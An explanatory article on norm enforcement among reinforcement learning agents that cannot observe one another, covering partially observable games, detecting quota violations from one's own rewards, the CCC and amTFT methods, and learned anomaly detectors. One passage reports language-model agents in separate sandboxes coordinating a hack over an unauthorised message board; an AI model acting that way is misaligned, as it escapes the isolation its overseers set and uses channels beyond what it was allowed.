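# Norm enforcement among reinforcement learning agents that cannot observe one another

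## What each agent sees and what the rules require

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts on an environment, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. When several agents learn in one environment, one agent's gain can be another's loss, and whoever runs the environment often sets rules, such as a catch quota in a shared fishery, a duty to yield at a crossing or a ban on false advertising. Norm enforcement is the study of how to make agents follow such rules when they are able to break them. This has become a practical question as agents that run on language models have spread. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) gives the example of marketing agents that learn to post misleading content because they compete for users' attention.

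In *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019) consider a harder form of the problem. Most agents obey the rules, a few get higher rewards by breaking them, and there is no police force or court. Each agent sees only its own situation, actions and rewards, and decides "in complete isolation of other agents". The question is whether the obedient agents can do anything to make obeying more rewarding for the others than breaking the rules. The answer depends heavily on how literally one takes "complete isolation". Truly isolated agents have no way to enforce rules against one another, but agents that share a lake, a road or a market can still affect each other's rewards.

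### The model

The standard model for this setting is the partially observable Markov game, which some researchers call a partially observable stochastic game. The survey *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats the two names as synonyms and credits the model to a 2004 paper by Hansen and colleagues. At each time step, the world is in some state, which agents may see only in part. Each agent receives an observation, picks an action and receives its own reward. The next state depends on all the agents' actions and on chance.

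*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines a game with n agents as having a set of states S and, for each agent i, a set of actions Aᵢ and a set of observations Oᵢ. A transition rule T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that state s′ follows state s when the agents take the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). An observation rule Z(o | s′, a) gives the probability that they then receive the observations o = (o₁, …, oₙ). Each agent's reward function Rᵢ(s, a, s′) depends on the joint action, so one agent's action can reduce another's reward.

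An agent chooses its actions according to a policy, πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), which gives the probability of action aᵢ given the history hᵢ of the agent's own past observations and actions. This history and the rewards the agent has received make up its own record, which is the only information it can act on.

Agents care about the future as well as the present, but usually less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its face value. Agent i tries to maximise the expected discounted sum

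Vᵢ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ].

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its undiscounted value, and a steady reward of 10 per step has a total discounted value of 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100.

Since every agent's value depends on everybody's policies, there is in general no single best joint policy. Game theorists look for an equilibrium instead, a set of policies from which no single agent gains by departing alone. Writing π₋ᵢ* for the policies of everyone except i, the condition is that

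Vᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ.

Nothing in this condition makes an equilibrium good for anyone. It only makes it stable.

A single agent that sees only part of its environment can keep a running estimate of the hidden state. Garrido-Merchán explains that this estimate loses nothing that matters, because everything the agent could know about the state comes from its own history. The method fails when there is a second agent, because what happens next then depends partly on the second agent's actions, which are based on a history the first agent has never seen. The first agent would need beliefs about the other's experience, then about the other's beliefs about its own experience, and so on, and in general no finite summary is enough. An agent trying to work out whether its neighbour has broken a rule must therefore also consider what the neighbour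 has seen and whom the neighbour suspects.

### Norms, rewards and constraints

In this model, a norm is a set of permitted policies. "Stop at a red light" permits every policy that stops whenever the agent observes a red light, and forbids the rest. An agent is compliant if its policy follows every norm, and a defector if its policy breaks at least one because doing so increases its reward. Since a defector can leave the permitted set, a norm differs from a mathematical constraint, which no available policy can violate.

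Ye and Steinhardt define a violation as a yes-or-no function of an agent's transcript, the list of what it observed and did. If norms were defined over policies instead, a fisher whose policy is to overfish only if a rival's boat sinks would be in breach from the start, even if the boat never sank and nobody could ever tell. Policies are more convenient for proofs, but transcripts are closer to what enforcement has to work with, because a punisher can respond only to something that happened.

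Writing the rules into the agents' rewards could remove the need for norms, but often nobody is in a position to do so, because a defector's reward function belongs to whoever built the defector. Some rules also cannot be expressed this way. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some sets of acceptable policies cannot be singled out by any reward function that depends only on the current step. For example, suppose a fishery has two grounds and two seasons, and the rule is to fish either the north or the south but to use the same ground in spring and autumn. The rule permits north–north and south–south, and forbids north–south and south–north. If a reward scores each season separately, each policy's total is a spring part plus an autumn part. The two permitted totals then have the same sum as the two forbidden totals, so the permitted policies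 cannot both score higher than both forbidden ones.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the exact condition for a set of policies to be the optimal set of some reward function: each state must have a list of allowed actions, and the set must contain every policy that keeps to those lists. A simple quota meets this condition, but rules about consistency across situations do not. Abel and colleagues also found failures outside contrived examples. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in almost every setting they tried, some of the sets could not be expressed this way. A reward that depended on the whole history could capture more rules, though they doubt that agents could learn well from it.

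Designers can enforce a norm in two ways. Regimentation makes the violation impossible, as when a harbour issues nets too small to hold more than the quota. A sanction lowers the violator's reward after the violation. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, the sanction is removal, so the agent earns nothing for the rest of the run.

Regimentation has the large advantage of requiring no evidence about any agent, but it is seldom available. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) calls the regimentation of all actions often difficult or impossible. The thesis *Governing Governance* (2017) adds that a hard barrier leaves no room for justified exceptions, such as a driver who has to speed in an emergency, and *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) lists lost autonomy among the drawbacks. *Institutional AI* (2026), on collusion between firms run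 by language models, still distinguishes regimentation from enforcement and adds a further task, revising norms that turn out to fail. Regimentation also requires an authority with power over the environment. Without one, the only option left is sanctions that the other agents can impose through their ordinary behaviour. To impose a sanction, they need some evidence that a violation occurred, preferably evidence about who committed it, and some way of affecting the violator's reward.

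### Two fishers and a quota

In a simple example, two fishers work one lake under a quota. When both respect it, each catches 10 a round on average. Catches vary with luck, with a standard deviation of 5, so if they follow a bell curve, each fisher catches between 5 and 15 in about two rounds out of three. On average, a fisher who breaks the quota catches 1 more and reduces the others' total catch by 2. With only two fishers, the other one bears the whole loss. Each cell of the table gives fisher 1's average catch, then fisher 2's.

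| | Fisher 2 complies | Fisher 2 violates |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher 1 complies | 10, 10 | 8, 11 |
| Fisher 1 violates | 11, 8 | 9, 9 |

Suppose fisher 2 violates in a fraction q of the rounds, whatever fisher 1 does. Fisher 1 then averages 10 − 2q by complying and 11 − 2q by violating, so violating earns 1 more for every value of q. The damage of 2 that fisher 1 causes by violating doesn't affect this difference, because it reduces fisher 2's reward. More patience doesn't help either. At γ = 0.9, permanent violation against a compliant partner is worth 110, and permanent compliance is worth 100. The same reasoning holds for fisher 2, so mutual violation is the only equilibrium in a single round. Each fisher then gets 9, but would get 10 if both complied.

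A learning agent can come to violate the rule without knowing the table. Garrido-Merchán shows that as long as the other agents hold their policies fixed, a learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem, whose solution is its best response to them. Here that response is to violate. Luck slows the learning but does not change its direction. After 200 rounds of each behaviour, the gap of 1 between the two averages is only about twice its standard error, so a fisher may need several hundred rounds to be sure that cheating yields more. Sun and colleagues measured a similar incentive to violate in trained agents that gather apples under a quota, where a lone violator collected 935.0 apples per episode and would have collected 728.1 by complying.

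The calculation assumes that fisher 2 behaves the same whatever fisher 1 does. Enforcement can change this, because if fisher 2 responds to violations, fisher 1 may no longer gain from them. Whether fisher 2 can respond depends on what it can see.

### How much one agent sees of another

As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, the environment in a Markov game determines what each agent observes, which may or may not include other agents' actions. It helps to rank the possibilities from most to least visibility of those actions.

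| What agents see of one another | In the fishery |
|---|---|
| All actions | Each fisher reads the other's full logbook |
| A noisy public signal | Both read the same posted fish count, which drops after a violation but also for other reasons |
| Private signals | Each takes a sonar reading and does not know the other's |
| Own rewards only | Each knows only its own catch |
| Nothing | Neither fisher's catch depends on what the other does |

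At the top of the ranking, each fisher can enforce the quota by respecting it until the other breaks it, then overfishing forever. A fisher who complies earns 10 every round, while one who violates the quota earns 11 once and 9 in every later round. With discount factor γ, compliance is at least as good when 10 / (1 − γ) ≥ 11 + 9γ / (1 − γ), or γ ≥ 1/2. Two moderately patient fishers can therefore keep the quota without any authority, provided that each sees what the other does.

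Lower down, the same threat becomes less reliable. With a noisy public signal, Garrido-Merchán notes, a punisher must sometimes punish an innocent partner. Still, both fishers read the same number, so both know when punishment is due. With private signals they lose this shared knowledge, so a fisher that starts punishing because of its own sonar reading may look like an unprovoked violator to a partner with a different reading. An agent's own reward is formally a private signal too, but it has a separate line because the agent needs no extra equipment to get it and, in the strict version of the problem, has no better information.

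Papers on "decentralised" agents rank very differently on this scale. In Mishra, Vasal and Vishwanath (2020), *Decentralized multi-agent reinforcement learning with shared actions*, each agent's state is private, but all agents see everyone's past actions and share one reward, so none has a motive to defect. Ye and Steinhardt also describe their systems as decentralised, but each agent in their simulated fishery sees what all the others harvested. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, give agents their own observations and rewards plus a public record of who punished whom. Even Sun and colleagues relax their opening premise by letting agents know one another's positions and observe how much of the shared resource each has taken. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) ranks nearer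 the bottom, because each agent learns independently from its own partial view and its own reward. Readers can therefore conclude little from a result about "decentralised" enforcement without knowing which of these settings produced it.

"Decentralised" can also mean different things depending on when the agents are separate. Under centralised training with decentralised execution, a developer trains all the policies together, often with a component that reads every agent's observations, and separates the agents only when they are deployed. "Decentralised" then means only that they do not communicate at run time. In decentralised learning, the agents are also separate while they learn, apart from whatever specific information they exchange. The enforcement problem belongs to decentralised learning, because it arises when there is no central authority. A developer who trains every agent is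 in effect that authority and can simply train them all to comply.

Vinitsky and colleagues find that most decentralised methods that reliably reach good outcomes in social dilemmas require agents to publish or redistribute their rewards. The agents' owners may refuse to publish rewards for privacy or competitive reasons, and people who share the environment cannot publish theirs at all. Vinitsky and colleagues read the literature as showing that agents that learn without shared information usually fail to resolve these dilemmas unless the environment happens to be favourable.

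### Complete isolation, taken literally

If the two fishers work separate lakes, fisher 1's states, observations and rewards depend only on its own actions and on chance. When fisher 2 breaks its quota, it lands 11 on average and fisher 1 still lands 10, so the violation harms no peer. Fisher 1 cannot detect the violation either. The usual measure of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is after a violation than after compliance. Here it equals 1 for every record fisher 1 could have, so fisher 1 cannot infer a violation from any record, however long. Nor can fisher 1 retaliate, since its actions do not affect fisher 2's rewards. Shared weather would not change this, because a storm over both lakes would make the two catches fall together whether or not fisher 2 had broken its quota.

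Agents designed to be isolated can still communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR, describes OpenAI agents that coordinated a hack over an unauthorised message board. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026) under the same title.

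When the fishers share one lake, any violation by fisher 2 that harms fisher 1 leaves at least some evidence in fisher 1's own catch record. Harming a peer means lowering its expected reward, and two distributions with different averages must differ. Some of fisher 1's possible catches must therefore be more probable after a violation than after compliance. An agent that sees only its rewards gets this evidence only after the harm has begun. Fisher 1 can also respond by overfishing in turn, which lowers fisher 2's reward from 11 to 9, below the 10 it would have had under mutual compliance.

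This last step requires that each fisher's actions affect the other. If they fish a river and fisher 2 is upstream, fisher 2's violation harms fisher 1 and gives it evidence of the violation, but nothing fisher 1 does downstream affects fisher 2.

The shared lake helps much less with rules that protect only outsiders. Suppose a rule forbids a cheap fuel that pollutes a nearby beach but doesn't harm the fish. The other fisher could still punish a violation by overfishing, but its catches wouldn't reveal the violation, and it has no reason of its own to look for one. The problem is worse with pricing. Ye and Steinhardt cite work in which pricing agents that compete for profit settle on prices above the competitive level, at the expense of consumers. Rival sellers tend to gain when prices stay high, so the peers who would have to punish overpricing benefit from it.

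Even when a quota protects the fishers themselves, the evidence of a violation may be weak. Fisher 2's violation changes fisher 1's average catch by 2, but luck alone makes fisher 1's catch vary with a standard deviation of 5.

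## Detecting a violation from one's own rewards

Each catch depends so much on luck that one bad round is almost no evidence of a violation, but a long run of bad rounds can be good evidence. Statistics can be used to calculate fairly exactly how long the run has to be.

### When detection is possible at all

A violation is detectable only if it changes the probability distribution of something that somebody sees. Let P be the distribution of an observer's record when fisher 2 complies, and Q the distribution when it violates. A detector is any rule that labels an agent compliant or defecting from the available data. *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* (2025) gives the lowest error probability that any such rule can reach from one observation x, if compliance has prior probability π:

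Σₓ min{ π P(x), (1 − π) Q(x) }.

For each possible observation, the best rule picks the more probable explanation and is wrong when the other one is true. If P and Q are identical, its error rate is the smaller of π and 1 − π, the same as ignoring the observation and always picking the explanation that was more probable beforehand.

Whether a violation can be detected depends on who the observer is and what it is doing. If two fishers use separate lakes, a harbour master who weighs fisher 2's catch can detect a violation that fisher 1 cannot. A fisher that stays in port catches nothing whether or not its neighbour cheats, so it cannot learn about violations from its own catch.

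### How many rounds it takes

Suppose fisher 1 averages its catches over n rounds and labels fisher 2 a defector if the average is below 9, halfway between the 10 it expects under compliance and the 8 it expects under violation. Fisher 1 can raise a false alarm by labeling a compliant agent a defector, or miss a violation by failing to label a defector. Changing the threshold makes one error less likely but the other more likely, and only more rounds reduce both.

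The average of n independent catches has a standard deviation of 5/√n. On a bell curve, 5% of outcomes lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. For a false alarm rate of 5%, the distance from 10 down to the bar must therefore equal 1.645 × 5/√n. The bar is 1 below 10, so √n is about 8.2 and n is about 68. By symmetry the rate of missed violations is then also 5%. In general, with both errors at 5%,

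n = (2 × 1.645 × σ / d)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward and d is the harm per round.

If the same total harm is spread over ten victims, each loses only 0.2 a round. This is a tenth of what a single victim would lose, so each victim needs a hundred times as many rounds to detect it.

| Situation | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| One victim loses 2 a round | about 68 |
| The same, with both errors at 1% | about 135 |
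| The same as the first row, with a standard deviation of 10 | about 270 |
| Ten victims lose 0.2 a round each | about 6,760 each |
| The same ten victims add up their catches | about 680 |

Agents need only a little more observation to be more certain of a violation, but far more to detect harm that is spread thinly across many victims. Pooling records helps a lot, but even ten victims who share all their records need ten times as long as a single victim who bore the whole harm would, because pooling adds up the random variation in their rewards as well as their losses.

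The inverse-square rule doesn't depend much on the bell curve. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) defines a test's sample complexity as the smallest number of observations for which the two error rates sum to at most 1/10, which matches the 5% each used here. Up to a constant factor, this number is 1 divided by the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions P and Q, which measures how little they overlap. For two bell curves with the same spread σ and means that differ by a small amount d, the squared distance is proportional to d²/σ², so the number of observations needed is proportional to σ²/d².

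The figure of 68 rounds is optimistic because it assumes that catches in successive rounds are independent and that fisher 1 knows what the lake yields when everyone complies. But a poor season usually lasts more than one round. If the correlation between successive catches is 0.5 and fades geometrically over later rounds, fisher 1 needs about three times as many rounds. In the robust version of the problem, the tester knows each distribution only roughly, and a test must work for every distribution that compliance or violation might produce. If a warm year could also lower the average catch under compliance to 8, the two sets of distributions overlap, and no number of rounds is enough. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) notes that teammates' unobserved behaviour may also give an agent with a partial view confusing reward signals.

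The share of accused fishers who are guilty also depends on how common cheating is. If one fisher in twenty cheats, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of honest fishers and misses 5% of cheats will flag as many honest fishers as cheats, so only half of the accused are guilty. This is why *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) treats two versions of the problem separately. One limits the two error rates, and the other starts from a prior probability and limits the overall chance of a mistake.

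Slow detection weakens deterrence even when it is accurate. Suppose fisher 1 begins to overfish permanently n rounds after fisher 2 starts to violate. Fisher 2 gains 1 a round until then and loses 1 a round afterwards, so complying is at least as good for fisher 2 only if γⁿ ≥ 1/2. For n = 1, this is the earlier condition, γ ≥ 1/2. For n = 68, γ must be at least about 0.99, and for n = 6,760, at least about 0.9999. Testing after every round and stopping once the evidence is clear roughly halves fisher 1's average wait, but the wait still depends on d and σ in the same way.

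### Knowing who did it

Attribution means working out which agent committed a detected violation. With two fishers, this is trivial, because if fisher 1 can rule out bad luck and bad weather, only fisher 2 is left. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) restrict their method to two players partly because each agent then has only one other agent to suspect or punish.

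With ten fishers, fisher 1's catch falls by the same amount whether fisher 3 or fisher 7 is overfishing. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is 1, so observing more rounds makes fisher 1 more certain that someone is cheating but doesn't help it identify who. Fisher 1 can identify the culprit only if different culprits affect its catch differently. Suppose fisher 3 works nearby and its violations reduce fisher 1's catch by two fish a round, while fisher 7's reduce it by half a fish. Even then, fisher 1's average catch is the same whether fisher 7 violates in every round or fisher 3 violates in one round out of four. No general method in this literature identifies the culprit among many agents from one agent's rewards alone.

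A related problem arises when the unseen act is helpful. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Malenfant and Richards, describes a small grid world in which two agents need the same key to open their own doors, and both get an extra reward if both doors open. An agent that finds the key cannot tell whether its partner left it there. Malenfant and Richards call assigning credit for such an act "essentially impossible", and every algorithm they first tried obtained the joint reward less often than agents acting at random. One simple type of learner improved when it received its own last action as an input. This helped it connect dropping the key with the later reward, but it still could not tell from that input what the other agent had done.

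Knowing exactly who committed a violation may not be enough if each agent has only its own experience. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues let learning agents choose partners for a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each agent remembered the last thing every other agent had done to it, so it always knew whom to blame. Even so, both players cooperated in fewer than 20% of games. This rose to just over 40% when both members of a pair learned from each choice of partner. When one randomly chosen third agent also watched each game, mutual cooperation exceeded 90% in a population of 30.

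Repeated contact also matters for enforcement. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) considers games in which a donor can give up some of its own reward to help a recipient, only the recipient sees the choice, and the two never meet again. The recipient knows who refused to help, but the refusal cannot affect what later happens to the donor. The only equilibrium is that nobody helps, however patient the agents are.

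### Consequentialist conditional cooperation

*Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) proposed the best-known method for judging a partner purely by one's own rewards. An agent using this method, called CCC, cooperates as long as its average reward is good enough and defects otherwise. Cooperating here means following the policy pair that maximises the two players' combined reward, which in the fishery means keeping the quota.

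A CCC agent needs two numbers. The first, ρ_CC, is its long-run average reward when both players cooperate, and ρ_CD is its average when it cooperates and its partner defects. It sets a threshold between them,

T = (1 − α)ρ_CC + αρ_CD,

where α, between 0 and 1, is its leniency. In the fishery, ρ_CC = 10 and ρ_CD = 8, so α = 0.25 gives T = 9.5. The agent compares T with the average of all its rewards so far. It cooperates while the average is above T and plays the defecting policy while it is at or below T.

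Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two long-run guarantees. If the partner always cooperates, both players' average rewards converge to what mutual cooperation would give. If the partner's policy holds the CCC agent's long-run average reward below T, the partner's own average reward is at most what it would get from mutual defection, which is less than it would get from mutual cooperation.

The proof of the first guarantee relies on T being below ρ_CC. Against a cooperative partner, the CCC agent's total reward eventually exceeds the total needed to average T by any given margin. When the margin is large enough, the chance that a run of low rewards ever erases it is arbitrarily small. With probability approaching 1, the agent therefore defects only a finite number of times, which does not affect the long-run average. For the second guarantee, if the agent's average reward settles below T, the agent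 always defects from some point on. The defecting policies form an equilibrium, so the partner can do no better than defect in return.

The proofs need several assumptions:

- There are two players, their rewards are bounded, and they care about long-run averages, with no discounting.
- The game is reward-ergodic. For any pair of policies, average rewards settle at the same value wherever the game starts. A lake whose fish stock can collapse for good may fail this condition, because the long-run catch then depends on whether the collapse has happened.
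- If there are several cooperative policy pairs, the players can mix them without loss. Otherwise they could both mean to cooperate and still get in each other's way.
- Mutual defection is an equilibrium that is worse for both players than mutual cooperation.
- Against a cooperator, an agent that defects some of the time earns at least as much as one that never does.

The last assumption fails when switching between policies reduces the agent's reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer give the example of a room where cooperating means walking to the left side and defecting means walking to the right, so an agent that keeps switching gets stuck in the middle. To fix this, they use a lower threshold for starting to punish and a higher one for returning to cooperation, so the agent stays with each policy longer.

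The second guarantee still allows fisher 2 to profit from violations. If fisher 2 violates in a fraction q of rounds while fisher 1 complies, fisher 1 averages 10 − 2q. The threshold is 10 − 2α, so fisher 1 does not punish in the long run as long as q is less than α. With α = 0.25, fisher 2 can break the quota in almost a quarter of all rounds and average almost 10.25, compared with 10 for full compliance. If fisher 1 is very lenient, fisher 2 can profit even from violating in every round. With α = 0.9, the threshold is 8.2, and fisher 1 overfishes in one round in five, just enough to keep its own average there. Fisher 2 then averages 10.6. The theorem still holds because fisher 1's average never settles below T, but in this case it does not deter fisher 2.

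Averaging over the whole past also makes the agent slow to react. After 1,000 honest rounds at an average of 10, fisher 2 could violate for about 333 rounds before fisher 1's average fell to 9.5. The agent is slow to forgive for the same reason, although a partner can speed this up by giving the CCC agent extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer compare to apologising with flowers.

### Setting the threshold in a finite game

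Real games end, so Peysakhovich and Lerer replaced the fixed threshold with one that changes over time. Before play, they train a cooperative and a defecting policy for each player. During play, the agent simulates a batch of games between two cooperators and another batch between a cooperator and a defector, 32 of each in their experiments. At each step it finds the q-th percentile of the total rewards so far in the cooperative batch, R̄_CC, and the mean total of a cooperator facing a defector, R̄_CD. The agent defects if its own total is below

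(1 − α)R̄_CC + αR̄_CD.

The low percentile allows for bad luck, different starting positions and partners with slightly different cooperative policies. In the fishery, with q = 10% and α = 0.05, the threshold after 68 rounds is a total catch of about 623. Fisher 1's catch falls below that about 8% of the time with an honest partner and stays above it about 3% of the time with a constant violator. After only ten rounds, the rule misses about half of all constant violators. The agent repeats the check at every step, so an honest partner is more likely to trigger punishment at some point in the game than at any one step.

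This procedure uses much more information than the agent's own record. The agent needs a simulator of the game, and the cooperative policies come from training in which each player receives the sum of both players' rewards. During play, CCC judges the partner using only its own rewards, but it compares them with a standard that a developer has already supplied.

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested CCC in a game called Fishery. Two agents live on opposite sides of a lake, and each sees only its own half, a grid of 5 by 5 cells. Young fish appear on either side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 and a mature fish 3, so an agent that catches a young fish gains 1 but deprives its partner of a possible 3. They trained 50 pairs of agents selfishly, which learned to catch every fish, and 50 pairs for the combined reward, which learned to let young fish go. In games of 1,000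 steps, CCC agents cooperated with cooperators and with each other, and soon stopped letting defectors exploit them.

Fishery suits the method well because a violation does great harm to one victim within a few steps, and the only other agent is the culprit.

### Outcomes and intentions

Lerer and Peysakhovich had already proposed a method that judges the partner's actions rather than the agent's own rewards, in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017). An agent using this method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), observes its partner's action at each step. If the action differs from what the cooperative policy recommends, the agent estimates how much the partner can expect to gain from it, either with a learned value function or by simulation. In the simulated version, it plays out one batch of games from the partner's actual action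 and another from the recommended action, and takes the difference in the partner's average reward. The agent adds these gains to a running debit. When the debit passes a threshold, the agent defects just long enough for the partner to lose more than it gained, then cooperates again.

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that cooperation is the partner's best response if, in every state, the largest one-step gain from cheating, divided by the discount factor, is smaller than the partner's loss from mutual defection. In the fishery, the gain is 1 and the loss is 1/(1 − γ), so γ must exceed 1/2, which is essentially the condition for fishers who can read each other's logbooks. The 68-round delay disappears because the agent sees the violation itself.

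An amTFT agent must see its partner's actions, know enough about the state to predict their effects, and know what the partner's rewards are. Peysakhovich and Lerer say this approach is complex or impossible to implement when agents see only part of the state.

They compared the two methods in the Pong Player's Dilemma, a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 and the opponent loses 2. Both players do best if nobody scores. The agents see everything in this game, so both methods can work. They also built a risky version, in which a player who concedes a point loses 2/p with probability p and nothing otherwise. With p = 0.1, the player loses 20 one time in ten, so the expected loss is still 2. They used the same 18 trained pairs of agents in both versions.

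In the table, "self" is a strategy's average reward against itself. "Safety" is its reward against a defector minus what a defector would get against that same opponent, so a large negative number means that defectors exploit it. "Incentive" is how much more its partner earns by always cooperating than by always defecting.

| Strategy | Self | Safety | Incentive | Self (risky) | Safety (risky) | Incentive (risky) |
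|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Always defect | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 | −5.8 | 0 | −22.6 |
| CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In the ordinary game, CCC does slightly better than amTFT on all three measures and needs much less computation. In the risky game, CCC's safety score falls from −4.6 to −12.2 and its incentive score falls from 3.3 to −5.7, so a partner earns more by defecting against it than by cooperating. amTFT's incentive score hardly changes.

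The expected harm is the same in both games, so the difference comes from variance. In the ordinary game, an agent loses exactly 2 for every point it concedes. In the risky game, it still loses 2 on average, but with a standard deviation of 6. Judging by the scores for the ordinary game, a defector scores about a dozen points against a pure cooperator. In the risky game, the chance that the agent loses nothing on the first six points is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, and the chance that it loses nothing on all twelve is about 28%. A CCC agent that has lost nothing yet has no reason to punish, and by the time it loses 20, much of the game may be over. The long-run guarantees still hold, but a game of 1,000 steps is too short for them to help. Peysakhovich and Lerer also conclude, in general terms, that detection takes longer when rewards are noisier and when the starting state affects the game for longer.

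An agent that judges by outcomes can also blame a partner who did nothing wrong. Peysakhovich and Lerer discuss a 2009 experiment by Cushman and colleagues in which one person chooses between two dice to decide how to split some money. One die usually gives an even split, and the other usually gives an unfair one. A CCC agent would blame a partner who picked the fair die and got an unlucky roll, whereas an agent that judges intentions would look at which die the partner chose. The human subjects relied heavily on the roll. This result is awkward for norm enforcement because a norm restricts what an agent does, and getting an unlucky roll doesn't violate it.

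An agent that judges its partner's actions can mistake a harmless difference for a defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested a strategy that defects forever once its partner departs from the moves that the strategy's own cooperative policy would have made. In a coin-collecting game, this strategy earned only 2 against itself, compared with 63 for amTFT, because two agents can both cooperate without making identical moves. Counting only actions that bring the partner an expected gain avoids most of these false alarms.

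### Later work

In most research since then, agents can still observe some of the other agent's behaviour. Clifton and Riché, in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, make the hypothesis test explicit, with cooperation as the default assumption, but apply it to the partner's observed actions. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) examines whether agents can cooperate without seeing one another's rewards. Each agent applies a model of its own rewards to what another agent observes, and all the games in the main experiments are fully observable. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference* starts from a partially observable Markov game but assumes that agents know one another's rewards.

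Morri and colleagues come closer to CCC. Their agent learns only from its own reward, and it measures a defection by how much less the partner's action is worth to the agent than the action expected from a cooperator. It adds these shortfalls to a running total that cannot go below zero, and defects for a fixed number of steps once the total passes a threshold. The floor at zero removes one of CCC's weaknesses, because a partner cannot build up credit through good behaviour and use it to offset later defections. But the agent sees the full state and the partner's actions, so it doesn't have to infer a violation from a noisy catch.

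With that information the method works very well in simple games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two agents trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, ended up defecting against each other, with a combined reward of 2 a round. When Morri and colleagues replaced one of them with their switching agent, the combined reward rose to 5.99 out of a possible 6. Results were less clear in a game where the agents must clean a river for apples to grow. The combined reward was 14 for two PPO agents, 16 with the switching agent and 18 with a version that never punished, and the margins of error over five runs overlapped. In that game an agent that only picks apples may be free-riding or may be doing its half of a sensible division of labour, so seeing all its actions isn't enough to tell whether it deserves punishment.

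## Detectors that see part of what others do

Fisher 1 needs about 68 rounds to detect a violation from its own catch. If it can also see some of what fisher 2 does, it may need only a few. Some researchers use this extra information to train a model that predicts what an agent normally does, then flag departures from the prediction. Others use logic, either to work out which unseen actions are consistent with what was observed or to replace a rule that nobody can check with a checkable one.

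### Predicting another agent's actions

Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a detector for teams of agents that share one reward. They first trained the team and froze its policies. Then they trained recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, to predict a teammate's next action from the watching agent's own observations. Each network learned from 20,000 episodes of the team playing normally.

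At step t, the network gives a probability pₜ(a) for every action a open to the watched agent. The watcher then sees the action aₜ that the agent actually took. The normality score is an average over the last w steps,

cₜ = (1/w) Σ log[ pₗ(aₗ) / maxₐ pₗ(a) ], summed over l = t − w + 1, …, t,

and the watcher raises an alarm when cₜ falls below a threshold β. A step adds 0 to the sum if the agent took the action that the network thought most probable, and a negative number otherwise.

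Suppose the network predicts that a fisher will go to the north ground with probability 0.6, go to the south ground with probability 0.3 and stay in port with probability 0.1. These choices score 0, −0.69 and −1.79. A fisher that behaves as predicted averages −0.39, while one that always stays in port averages −1.79. If the choices on different days are independent, a normal fisher has a one in a thousand chance of staying in port three days running, so three days in port are enough to make the watcher suspicious. Dividing by the largest probability allows for the network's uncertainty. If the network gives all three choices the same probability, each one scores 0 and the watcher learns nothing from the fisher's choice.

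This score measures only how badly the agent's normal behaviour explains its actions. It is not a likelihood ratio, because the network has no model of a violation.

Kazari and colleagues tested the detector in two StarCraft II battles, a game of tag in which three agents hunt a prey (MPE-Tag), and Level-Based Foraging, in which five agents collect food on a grid. In each test, an attacker made one agent misbehave by either choosing its actions or altering its observations. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that the detector rates a random episode with misbehaviour as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

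| Game | Attacker chooses actions | Attacker alters observations |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 5 units | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| StarCraft, 10 units | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| MPE-Tag | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.979 | 0.873 |

An alarm from any teammate counted as a detection, so these figures are for the whole team. In the larger StarCraft battle, detection took fewer than 10 steps on average in episodes of up to 150 steps, with almost no false alarms. StarCraft units have more than ten possible actions, some of which a normal unit almost never takes. MPE-Tag has only five, all about equally likely at the start, so detection took a larger share of the 25-step episode.

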